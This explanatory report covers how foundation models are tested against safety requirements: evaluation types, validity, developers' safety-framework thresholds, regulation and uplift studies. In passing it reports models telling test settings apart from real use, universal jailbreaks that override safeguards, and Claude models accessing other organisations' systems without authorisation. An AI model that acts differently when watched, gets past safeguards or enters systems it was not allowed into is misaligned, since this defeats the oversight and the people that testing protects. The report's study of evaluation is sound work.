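# Testing Foundation Models Against Agreed Safety Requirements, and the Role of Developers

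## What does it mean to test a foundation model against a safety requirement?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and calls the organisation that trains it the "provider". A safety requirement states what such a model, or the safeguards around it, must or must not do, such as that the model must not help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing a model against that requirement means choosing something measurable to stand for it, measuring that by a procedure fixed beforehand, and comparing the result with a pass mark. Someone then has to act on the result, which people other than the developer may want to check.

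Bridge builders and drug makers have worked this way for generations. Nearly every step is harder with foundation models, and specialists still disagree about what several of the terms mean.

### Why foundation models are hard to test

A crash helmet has one job, which a laboratory can imitate by dropping the helmet onto an anvil. A foundation model accepts anything a user can type, and often images and sound as well, so any set of test questions is a tiny sample of the inputs it will receive in use. Results from that sample are also a poor guide to how the model will respond to similar inputs. In *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that slight changes in the input can produce significant changes in the output.

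A foundation model also has no list of functions to check. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a foundation model picks up its abilities from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how training algorithms adjust the strength of the connections in a network whenever its outputs are wrong. No engineer coded the patterns that the network ends up using. Nobody specified most of the resulting abilities, and developers learn about them largely by trying the model out.

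Testers must also decide which version of a model to test. Google offered its Gemini 1.0 model in three sizes, and developers routinely change the filters between a model and its users. Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, which the Ada Lovelace Institute warned can override the developer's safety features. Most people don't use the model directly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (such as GPT-5) from the system (such as ChatGPT), which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A test result applies to one version in one configuration. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasted this with paracetamol tablets, which are uniform, so that a finding about one holds for millions, whereas a fault in one deployment of an AI model may be absent from the next.

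### From requirement to consequence

Engineers who test a new bridge may park loaded lorries on it and measure how far the deck sags. The requirement is that the bridge carry its traffic safely, and the criterion is a maximum sag under a given load. The test yields a measurement, the owner decides whether to open the road, an inspector goes over the records, and a builder who falsified them can expect to end up in court. The same chain applies to a foundation model. For the biological weapons example it might run like this:

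1. The requirement is that the model must not give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon.
2. A measurable criterion has to stand in for "meaningful help", which is not a quantity. A developer might choose the model's score on expert virology questions and set the limit at the score of human virologists.
3. The test puts those questions to the model under stated conditions.
4. The result is a score with a margin of error.
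5. The decision is to release the model, to add safeguards first, or to hold it back.
6. The outside check is someone else's confirmation that the developer ran the test as described and that the score supports the claim.
7. The consequence is whatever follows if the model failed or the claim was false: a delayed release, a fine, or nothing at all.

The step from requirement to criterion is the easiest to overlook. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that evaluators may confuse what they care about with the metric that stands in for it. Once they do, they can no longer judge whether the metric is a good one. In the example above, an evaluator who treats the virology score as the danger itself will not notice when the score stops tracking the danger. The last step, where a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, is weak for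 a different reason. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating that decision before release.

Testing a model follows the same order of steps as testing a bridge. The pass mark has to come first, since nobody would trust a limit that the builder chose after seeing the deck bend. But a pass is weaker evidence for a model than for a bridge. Engineers know from mechanics that a bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty. No comparable theory covers foundation models, and a model that refuses a hundred phrasings of a dangerous request may comply with the next. Engineers can also test girders and joints separately and use the results to predict how the whole bridge will behave. The US standards agency NIST says in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that such methods are often difficult to apply to AI systems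 or need adapting, and that evaluators will often have to settle for probabilities.

Testing a model differs from testing a bridge in two further ways. People who want to misuse a model search for its weak points, which lorries crossing a bridge do not do. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, while a bridge sags by the same amount whether or not an inspector is present. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

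### Capability, propensity and safeguards

An evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about a stated property of a model. Three kinds of evaluation matter for safety, and they support different claims.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester makes it perform at its best. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, includes one that used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions on which human experts scored 22.0%. Among the comparison models, Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7%, Llama 4 Maverick 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b 40.7%. The margins of error were seven or eight percentage points either way, so only gpt-oss-120b scored clearly higher than the experts, while the coding model scored about the same as they did. These results are useful evidence of what a model knows, but they don't establish whether it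 would be much help to a novice at a laboratory bench.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models with access to dangerous tools will choose to use them, particularly under pressure. It found that this tendency was largely independent of general capability, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly describes a system that assigns responsibilities to people. The system may be able to find the best allocation but still produce a worse one because of an age or gender bias, which a capability test would not detect.

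A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections hold when someone attacks them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are techniques that override a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. It found them in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that difference because both models fail, which is a reason to report how much effort an attack takes.

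The wording of a requirement often leaves open which kind of evidence is sufficient. "The model must not help a novice make a biological weapon" holds if the model lacks the knowledge, if it has the knowledge but reliably declines to share it, or if filters block the answer. Lack of ability is the easiest to argue, because it needs only a capability evaluation and does not depend on how the model behaves or how clever the attackers are. But this argument stops working as models become more capable. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The safety claim for those models then depended much more on the safeguards.

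### What makes a result count as evidence

Four terms describe the ways in which a test can be sound or unsound. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property that the tester claims to measure, so a virology quiz has it only as far as quiz answers track the ability to help someone make a pathogen. Internal validity is whether the result is accurate within the test setting and free of errors of method, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test setting, with real users and real tools. Reproducibility is whether other people get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. (The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, makes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility its quality standard for evaluations.)

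A sound test can still test the wrong thing, so engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use and therefore that the specification was the right one. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, a family of international standards on quality management. In its example, a software supplier verifies that the system matches the specifications it received, and the client validates that the system meets the needs of the business. A model that scores just under the virology limit has passed verification. But if novices get dangerous help from models that score well below the limit, the limit was wrong, and more careful scoring would not have revealed the error.

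Validation is the harder part for foundation models because it requires knowing how the model will be used. NIST notes that a developer has deep insight into the model but is unlikely to know what resellers, service providers and end users will do with it. End users know their own requirements but lack the technical insight, so nobody in the supply chain has both kinds of knowledge.

In AI policy, "verification" is also used more broadly to mean checking that a developer carried out a test as stated and that the claim based on it is true. This corresponds to the sixth link of the chain and matters most where developers test their own models. It does not replace validation, because an honest and accurate report can describe a test with a badly chosen pass mark.

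A testing standard is a shared document that sets out what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as a pass. An accountability framework is a set of rules about who must test, who must report and answer for the results, and what happens if they don't. Either can exist without the other. For example, a company can follow a good standard without having to answer to anyone for the results. A law can also require companies to test without specifying what score counts as failure.

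### From benchmarks to safety decisions

For a long time, researchers used AI tests mainly to compare methods. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a common score, showed whether a new technique beat the previous one, and little else depended on the result. That changed after 2023. In November of that year, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park declared that the most capable models pose particular safety risks. UK AISI has tested such systems since the same month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK and US governments obtained voluntary commitments from major companies to allow outside evaluations, and the EU wrote a duty to evaluate into its AI Act. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link test results to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues now write that highly consequential decisions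 about releasing models rest partly on benchmarks and evaluations, but caution that these vary widely in quality.

Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the literature. It found no agreed terminology or methods. Some interviewees took "evaluation" to mean tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of its effects on people once in use. Two described evaluation as part of auditing, and two others described the reverse. Researchers had built most existing safety tests for research purposes, and only a few were meant to assess how a model behaves in the real world. Interviewees also said that results might not change what companies did or whether they released a model. Sixteen interviews are few for a claim about a whole industry, but the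 finding about terms and methods did not depend on the interviews alone, and a year later Carro and colleagues still saw a lack of clarity about how to carry out evaluations.

Some of this has since been settled, mostly by governments. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In February 2026 the members listed eight points of consensus, which UK AISI published as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their objective before they start, disclose their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty of their results. They could not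 yet say how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, or how much detail to publish when a test involves dangerous abilities.

Their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July 2026. It sets out how an outside evaluator should choose, run and debug automatically marked tests. Although it has a glossary of more than twenty terms, the meaning of "evaluation" is still not quite settled. The network uses the word for a set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean, as part of its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

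A larger limit is that the joint guidance mostly covers capability evaluations. NAAIMES left out propensity evaluations, safeguard evaluations and experiments on how much a model helps a human user, though it said it may return to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names the testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, as a priority for the next round. The shared method is therefore most developed for the claim that developers of the strongest models find hardest to sustain, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The network also excluded the interpretation of results. Evaluators in all ten member jurisdictions can now follow the same advice on how to ask a model a set of virology questions, but the guidance does not set a score at which a release should stop.

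## Which safety requirements have been agreed, and by whom?

No government has set such a score either. Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on a list of dangers and a rough procedure, in which the developer chooses a threshold in advance, tests the model against it, and adds safeguards or stops if the model crosses it. Almost everywhere, the developer decides how high to set the threshold.

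### From Bletchley to Seoul

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this procedure in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* adopted the idea on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit. Part of it describes seven practices called "responsible capability scaling". It says a developer should assess the risks before it develops or deploys a model, set risk thresholds beforehand, decide which extra safeguards each threshold requires, and be ready to pause if a model reaches a threshold before those safeguards are in place. Ministers proposed no thresholds, and no company signed the document. The government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, partly because it hoped openness would increase public trust.

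Several companies made voluntary safety commitments in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to set risk thresholds when they made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. These conditions apply only to the form of the thresholds, so a company could meet all of them by setting thresholds so high that no foreseeable model would reach them.

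METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December.

### What the frameworks share

OpenAI's framework, a fairly typical example, defines two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it without safeguards that sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

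The companies come closest to agreeing on which dangers such a scheme should cover. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve name chemical or biological weapons (Cohere is the exception), and eleven name some form of cyberattack or malware. Only six cover AI that automates AI research, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

The twelve frameworks agree less about what to do. All of them contain deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the framework. Nine contain capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI give conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA give them only for development.

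Seven companies commit to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability. Magic and xAI have thresholds but no such commitment, and METR singles out both for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. A numerical limit on dangerous ability is easy to stay under if nobody tries hard to make the model score well, so it can be less strict than it looks.

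### One danger, three thresholds

The differences are clearest where several companies describe the same danger. The table gives three frameworks' thresholds for help with weapons, as METR quoted them in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
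| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" | enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Help to do what | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | act in "reference scenarios" for CBRN threats |
| Compared with what | tools available in 2021 | no baseline named | a world without generative AI |

Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but couldn't help spread it. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat, but might not cross Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the expected additional harm across its scenarios, which depends on guesses about how many people would try and how often they would succeed. The three companies could classify the model differently even if all of them were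 honest.

The baseline also matters, because a developer that compared each new model with the previous one could find a small increase every time and never reach a threshold, even if the increases added up to a large one. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines stay fixed while models improve.

Developers even define the same level names differently, so calling a model "not Critical" means little without knowing whose scale is being used. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, whereas Microsoft calls a person with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and has a separate category for people with less skill. A model that significantly lowered the barriers for someone in that low-skilled category to develop and deliver a known weapon would reach Microsoft's top level, "Critical". OpenAI would rate the same model "High", because its "Critical" level for biology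 requires a model to either help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

None of these definitions contains a number. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of risk assessment is still young. That is reasonable, but such thresholds leave a lot to judgement. For instance, OpenAI described versions of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but outsiders can't tell how far from the threshold that is.

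Some companies use numerical thresholds, but each has its own. Magic's policy calls for a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. xAI's 2025 framework limited models to answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Magic uses its figure to decide when to start testing for danger, while xAI uses its figure to measure refusals, so neither company could use the other's as a pass mark.

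### The European code

The EU's code of practice makes this habit of setting one's own thresholds a duty for developers that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The chapter requires every signatory to address four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

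For each risk, the developer first defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of increasing danger. Under the conditions METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the developer may also include propensities or estimates of risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. The developer then sets acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is sound. Finally, it tests the model, leaves a safety margin for the limits of its evidence, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

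For biological weapons, a developer might define three tiers. At the first, the model repeats what is in textbooks. At the second, it helps a trained biologist plan an experiment, and at the third, it enables a science graduate to complete one in a laboratory. If tests put the current model at the second tier, the developer might call the risk acceptable with filters in place and treat the third tier as the point where it stops. The rule about an unreached tier prevents a developer from defining only tiers that its model has already passed, which would leave no further threshold to watch for.

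The code does not fix how far apart the tiers should be or which one is unacceptable, so two developers can follow it faithfully and stop at different points. It is still more demanding than the Seoul text, because signatories have to justify their criteria in a framework they give to the European Commission's AI Office, and because a law with penalties backs the code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that it does.

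The one shared number in European law is a threshold in the AI Act. A model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The threshold determines who has to test, not whether a model passes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it leaves each large developer to define the capability thresholds that would signal such a risk. These figures can be precise because computing operations, casualties and dollars can be counted, while "meaningful help" does not yet have an accepted unit.

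### The White House Accord

The US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) All six companies are among the twelve in METR's comparison. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frameworks, did not sign.

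*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works as intended and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. A board committee receives reports from all of them.

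This is mostly an agreement about who checks whom. It provides for verification but little validation, since an auditor can confirm that the controls work without judging whether the company has set its thresholds at the right level.

One clause does state a requirement for the models themselves: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, this allows no incidents at all, and three of the signatories had already failed to meet it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The Accord has no rule for what should happen after another such case.

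The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so measurable requirements may still come. US officials had already been negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a July article that draws on Financial Times reporting (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The four layers do not include a release standard.

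Opinions differ on how much the companies have committed themselves to. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other governance questions unanswered.

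### From best practice to formal standards

The British government is also trying to turn general promises into technical detail. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development itself. That makes it harder to rely on a test just before release. AISI proposes to work with developers and other technical bodies, including the US government's AI testing centre, on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not seek to impose requirements.

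Unlike best practice, a formal standard is drafted by a recognised body, and national members comment and vote on it. The result is a fixed text that contracts and laws can refer to. The main international bodies in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so an auditor can certify the organisation without knowing how its model scores on any dangerous task. ISO and IEC are also producing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that adapts established software testing methods but leaves others to decide what score counts as safe.

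The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, began with the part of the AI Act that covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission asked them for these standards in 2023, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Developers of the largest foundation models can rely on the code of practice until a European standard for such models exists. The code leaves so many numbers unspecified partly because it is a stand-in for a formal standard.

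*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes what formal standards and companies' safety frameworks each lack. According to the memo, formal standards have the more developed terms and practices, which industries such as aviation and medical devices have tested over many years. But the standards for AI risk management predate general-purpose models and change less often than the companies' frameworks. In March 2025, the director of UK AISI said not to expect mature standards for the AI already in use while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology, as Hersey (2025) reports in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*. This is a real difficulty, but it can also become a permanent excuse, since developers will always be looking ahead to newer technology.

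### Should developers set the thresholds?

The case for letting developers set safety requirements rests on their knowledge and speed. They see a model months before anyone else, know how it was trained, and employ many of the people who understand what it can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, concedes in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that frontier labs have deep technical expertise. A company can also rewrite a threshold in weeks when a new danger appears, whereas a standards committee takes years. Their record also lends some support, because companies published thresholds for biological weapons before any legislature required them to.

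However, the company that sets a threshold also loses money if its model crosses it. Even a developer acting in good faith can read a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in several ways, and pressure from competitors gives it a reason to prefer the most lenient reading. All twelve frameworks include a procedure for revising the text, so a company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient. Separate thresholds also make results hard to compare, as the pathogen example showed, which weakens the pressure that publication is supposed to create.

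Developers' expertise also cannot settle a safety threshold on its own, because a threshold combines a finding about what the model can do with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Developers are well placed to make the finding, but knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority over the decision, which concerns people who never bought the product and would bear the harm if it went wrong. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI risk, and the first entry is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

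ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The standards could rise but never fall. This would stop a developer from lowering its standards shortly before a release. It would also make it hard to correct a standard that was too strict, which is quite likely when the tests are this new. However, the whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

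Like the companies, a regulator would have no agreed unit for measuring risk. If it wrote "no meaningful help to novices" into law, someone would still have to decide which score on which test met that requirement. A more promising approach is probably for public bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable and for developers to propose the measurements, which the regulator could reject. To judge those proposals, the regulator would need to examine the models itself. British authorities have no statutory power to do so, which is the second gap on the committee's list.

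## How is a requirement turned into a test with a pass mark?

Whoever sets the threshold, someone still has to get from a sentence to a number. Take the requirement that a model must not substantially help a novice to cause biological harm. The companies' thresholds differed over who counts as a novice, how much help is too much and what to compare it with, so a tester has to settle all three in writing before the test begins. An invented specification, much simpler than a real one would be, might look like this:

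| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm, and who could cause it | Someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience makes and releases a known pathogen |
| Property to measure | How much the model raises that person's chance of success |
| Operational definition | The success rate of people who have the model, compared with that of people who have only the internet |
| Proxy task | Harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills |
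| Metric | The share of participants who finish the work within eight weeks |
| Threshold | The model triples the success rate |
| Safety margin | The developer acts as soon as the rate doubles |
| Decision | No release until extra safeguards have passed their own tests |
| Retest | A new version, new tools, further training, or six months since the last test |

An operational definition states what someone would have to do and observe to measure a property. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework takes a similar approach. Its four-stage method starts from an organisation's testing objectives and ends with a set of tests that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

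Whether a model passes can depend on whether the test measures the relative or the absolute increase in the success rate. Suppose 2% of people succeed with the internet alone and 6% succeed with the model. The success rate triples, so the model crosses the threshold in the table. If the figures are instead 30% and 60%, the rate only doubles, but the model helps many more people succeed. If *N* people make the attempt, and *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the success rates without and with the model, the model adds *N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) successes. That is 4 per hundred attempts in the first case and 30 in the second.

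This seems a good reason to limit the difference rather than the ratio, but a ratio may carry over better from the test to the real task. The proxy task is probably easier than the real one, so a difference of 30 points in the test could shrink to almost nothing in reality. That a ratio would carry over better is also an assumption, and *N* is a guess in either case.

The safety margin is needed because the model's abilities change between tests. Users find better prompts and attach new tools, and a tester can also miss an ability the model already had. The retest conditions address the same problem by limiting how long anyone may rely on an old result.

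### From a quiz to a laboratory

The proxy task is the hardest entry to fill in. Nobody can test the requirement directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. Testers have three main substitutes, each closer to the harm and more expensive than the one before.

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run, because a computer can mark thousands of answers quickly and another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. But whoever wrote the question has already spotted the problem, described it in the right vocabulary and put the correct answer on the page. A novice whose cells have died has no such help and may not know that anything went wrong. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from NIST recommends automated benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, but warns that they work less well when people are part of what is being evaluated.

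A long task doesn't give the model a choice of answers. The model might have to plan an experiment, or use software to find a fault over many steps, and specialists mark the result against a list of criteria. Unlike a quiz, this shows whether the model can make a long series of decisions that fit together. It doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's advice, because an expert has usually written the instructions to the model and no one has to carry out its advice in a lab.

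An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose the model might also be more skilled or more determined, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the model.

The research group Active Site ran such a trial in 2025. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience either large language models (LLMs, which are text-based foundation models) or the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to complete hands-on tasks that stood in for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some people took this as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice.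 Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection and then join them together. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, a success rate of 21%, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many participants had requested incorrect fragments along with the correct ones. Judging by the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. If the success rate should be calculated from those 29, it could be as high as 41% for the lab work.

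The original analysts used "requested the correct materials" as a measure of "knew what to do". This measure lacked construct validity, even though the trial was the most realistic kind of test available. The reanalysis doesn't show that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have made some other mistake at the bench, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. But it does make the trial weaker evidence that the need for tacit knowledge will stop novices from harming themselves or others.

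Two other findings are relevant to the choice of proxy. The mid-2025 models did much worse when participants wrote poor prompts, which a quiz or a long task with expert instructions would not have revealed. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, so the trial's result was already out of date as a guide to newer models when the reanalysis appeared.

Even a perfect uplift study would omit parts of a real attack. Its participants work with a harmless substitute and on only some of the steps. They stop when the study ends, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for years or recruit a friend who knows how to culture cells.

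### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Some safety tests can clear a model, while others can confirm that it is unsafe. Airport security uses both kinds of check. A traveller who doesn't set off the metal detector goes through without a search. An alarm means only that someone should look in the traveller's bag, and finding a gun there confirms the threat.

A rule-out test uses a task that any dangerous model could do. A model that fails lacks something the harm requires, so the tester can stop. Passing is necessary for danger but does not establish it. A rule-in test uses a task that no harmless model could do, so a high score is sufficient to establish danger, but a low score leaves the question open.

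A quiz can serve as a rule-out test. If a model fails questions on basic virology even though the tester tried hard to get its best performance, it will not be much use as a tutor. For the reasons above, a quiz can hardly ever serve as a rule-in test. An uplift study comes closest, because if novices with the model succeed far more often at realistic work than novices without it, it is difficult to argue that the model gives no substantial help. A finding of no difference is much weaker evidence of safety, since the sample may have been too small or the participants may have used the model badly.

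Benchmarks lose even their limited use when they become saturated, meaning that nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. A saturated quiz can't rule out danger, because no model gets a low score any more, and a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because harmless models get high scores too. The small differences that remain between models' scores may come more from errors in the answer key than from knowledge of biology.

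This leaves a wide middle ground, where a model has passed every cheap test but nobody has run an expensive one. A specification needs a default for that case. "Add safeguards unless an uplift study shows no substantial help" and "release unless an uplift study shows substantial help" use the same tests and threshold, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Without a written default, the decision falls to people facing a launch deadline.

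### How to run an uplift study

As models approach the maximum score on quizzes, testers have to rely more on uplift studies, but the methods for running these are still unsettled. One difficulty is deciding what the comparison group can use. "The internet alone" was a clear condition when search engines returned lists of links, but many now return answers written by an AI model. If the comparison group can read those answers, the study measures the difference between two kinds of AI help. Excluding them means comparing the model with the internet as it used to be, which may be the right choice for a requirement with a fixed baseline.

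The US government has begun to write guidance on uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI, its AI testing centre at NIST, released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" for "super intelligence". CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the guidance could still change.

Researchers outside government have been working on the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers five principles and 33 guidelines, which draw on experience with trials in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Each guideline is a requirement with a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence. A reviewer could use the guidelines to check a study before it starts, but a study can meet every guideline on method and still use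 a badly chosen task.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found methodological problems at every stage. One emerging solution they document is to build shared libraries of standard tasks. These would make it easier to compare uplift between models, which is nearly impossible when each research group invents its own laboratory exercise. But, as with benchmarks, developers have a reason to train for the tasks once everyone uses the same ones.

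### When the requirement is about behaviour

Many requirements concern how a model acts, and these often come from long documents. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, usually called model specifications or "specs" (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). OpenAI's includes rules on dangerous content, honesty and the wording of refusals. A tester can split such a document into separate statements, write prompts that test each one, and have another model judge the answers.

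In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 118 statements from three documents: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented situations for each statement. For "be rationally optimistic", one was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The team kept 20 of the resulting prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. A judging model compared each answer with the statement and with examples of good and bad behaviour, then marked it as compliant or not.

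Ahmed and colleagues' main measure is three-way consistency, which is whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own specification according to the developer's own judging model. They present this consistency as a bare minimum. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. They report gaps of up to 20% across developers, although the highest and lowest of these scores are 17.6 percentage points apart.

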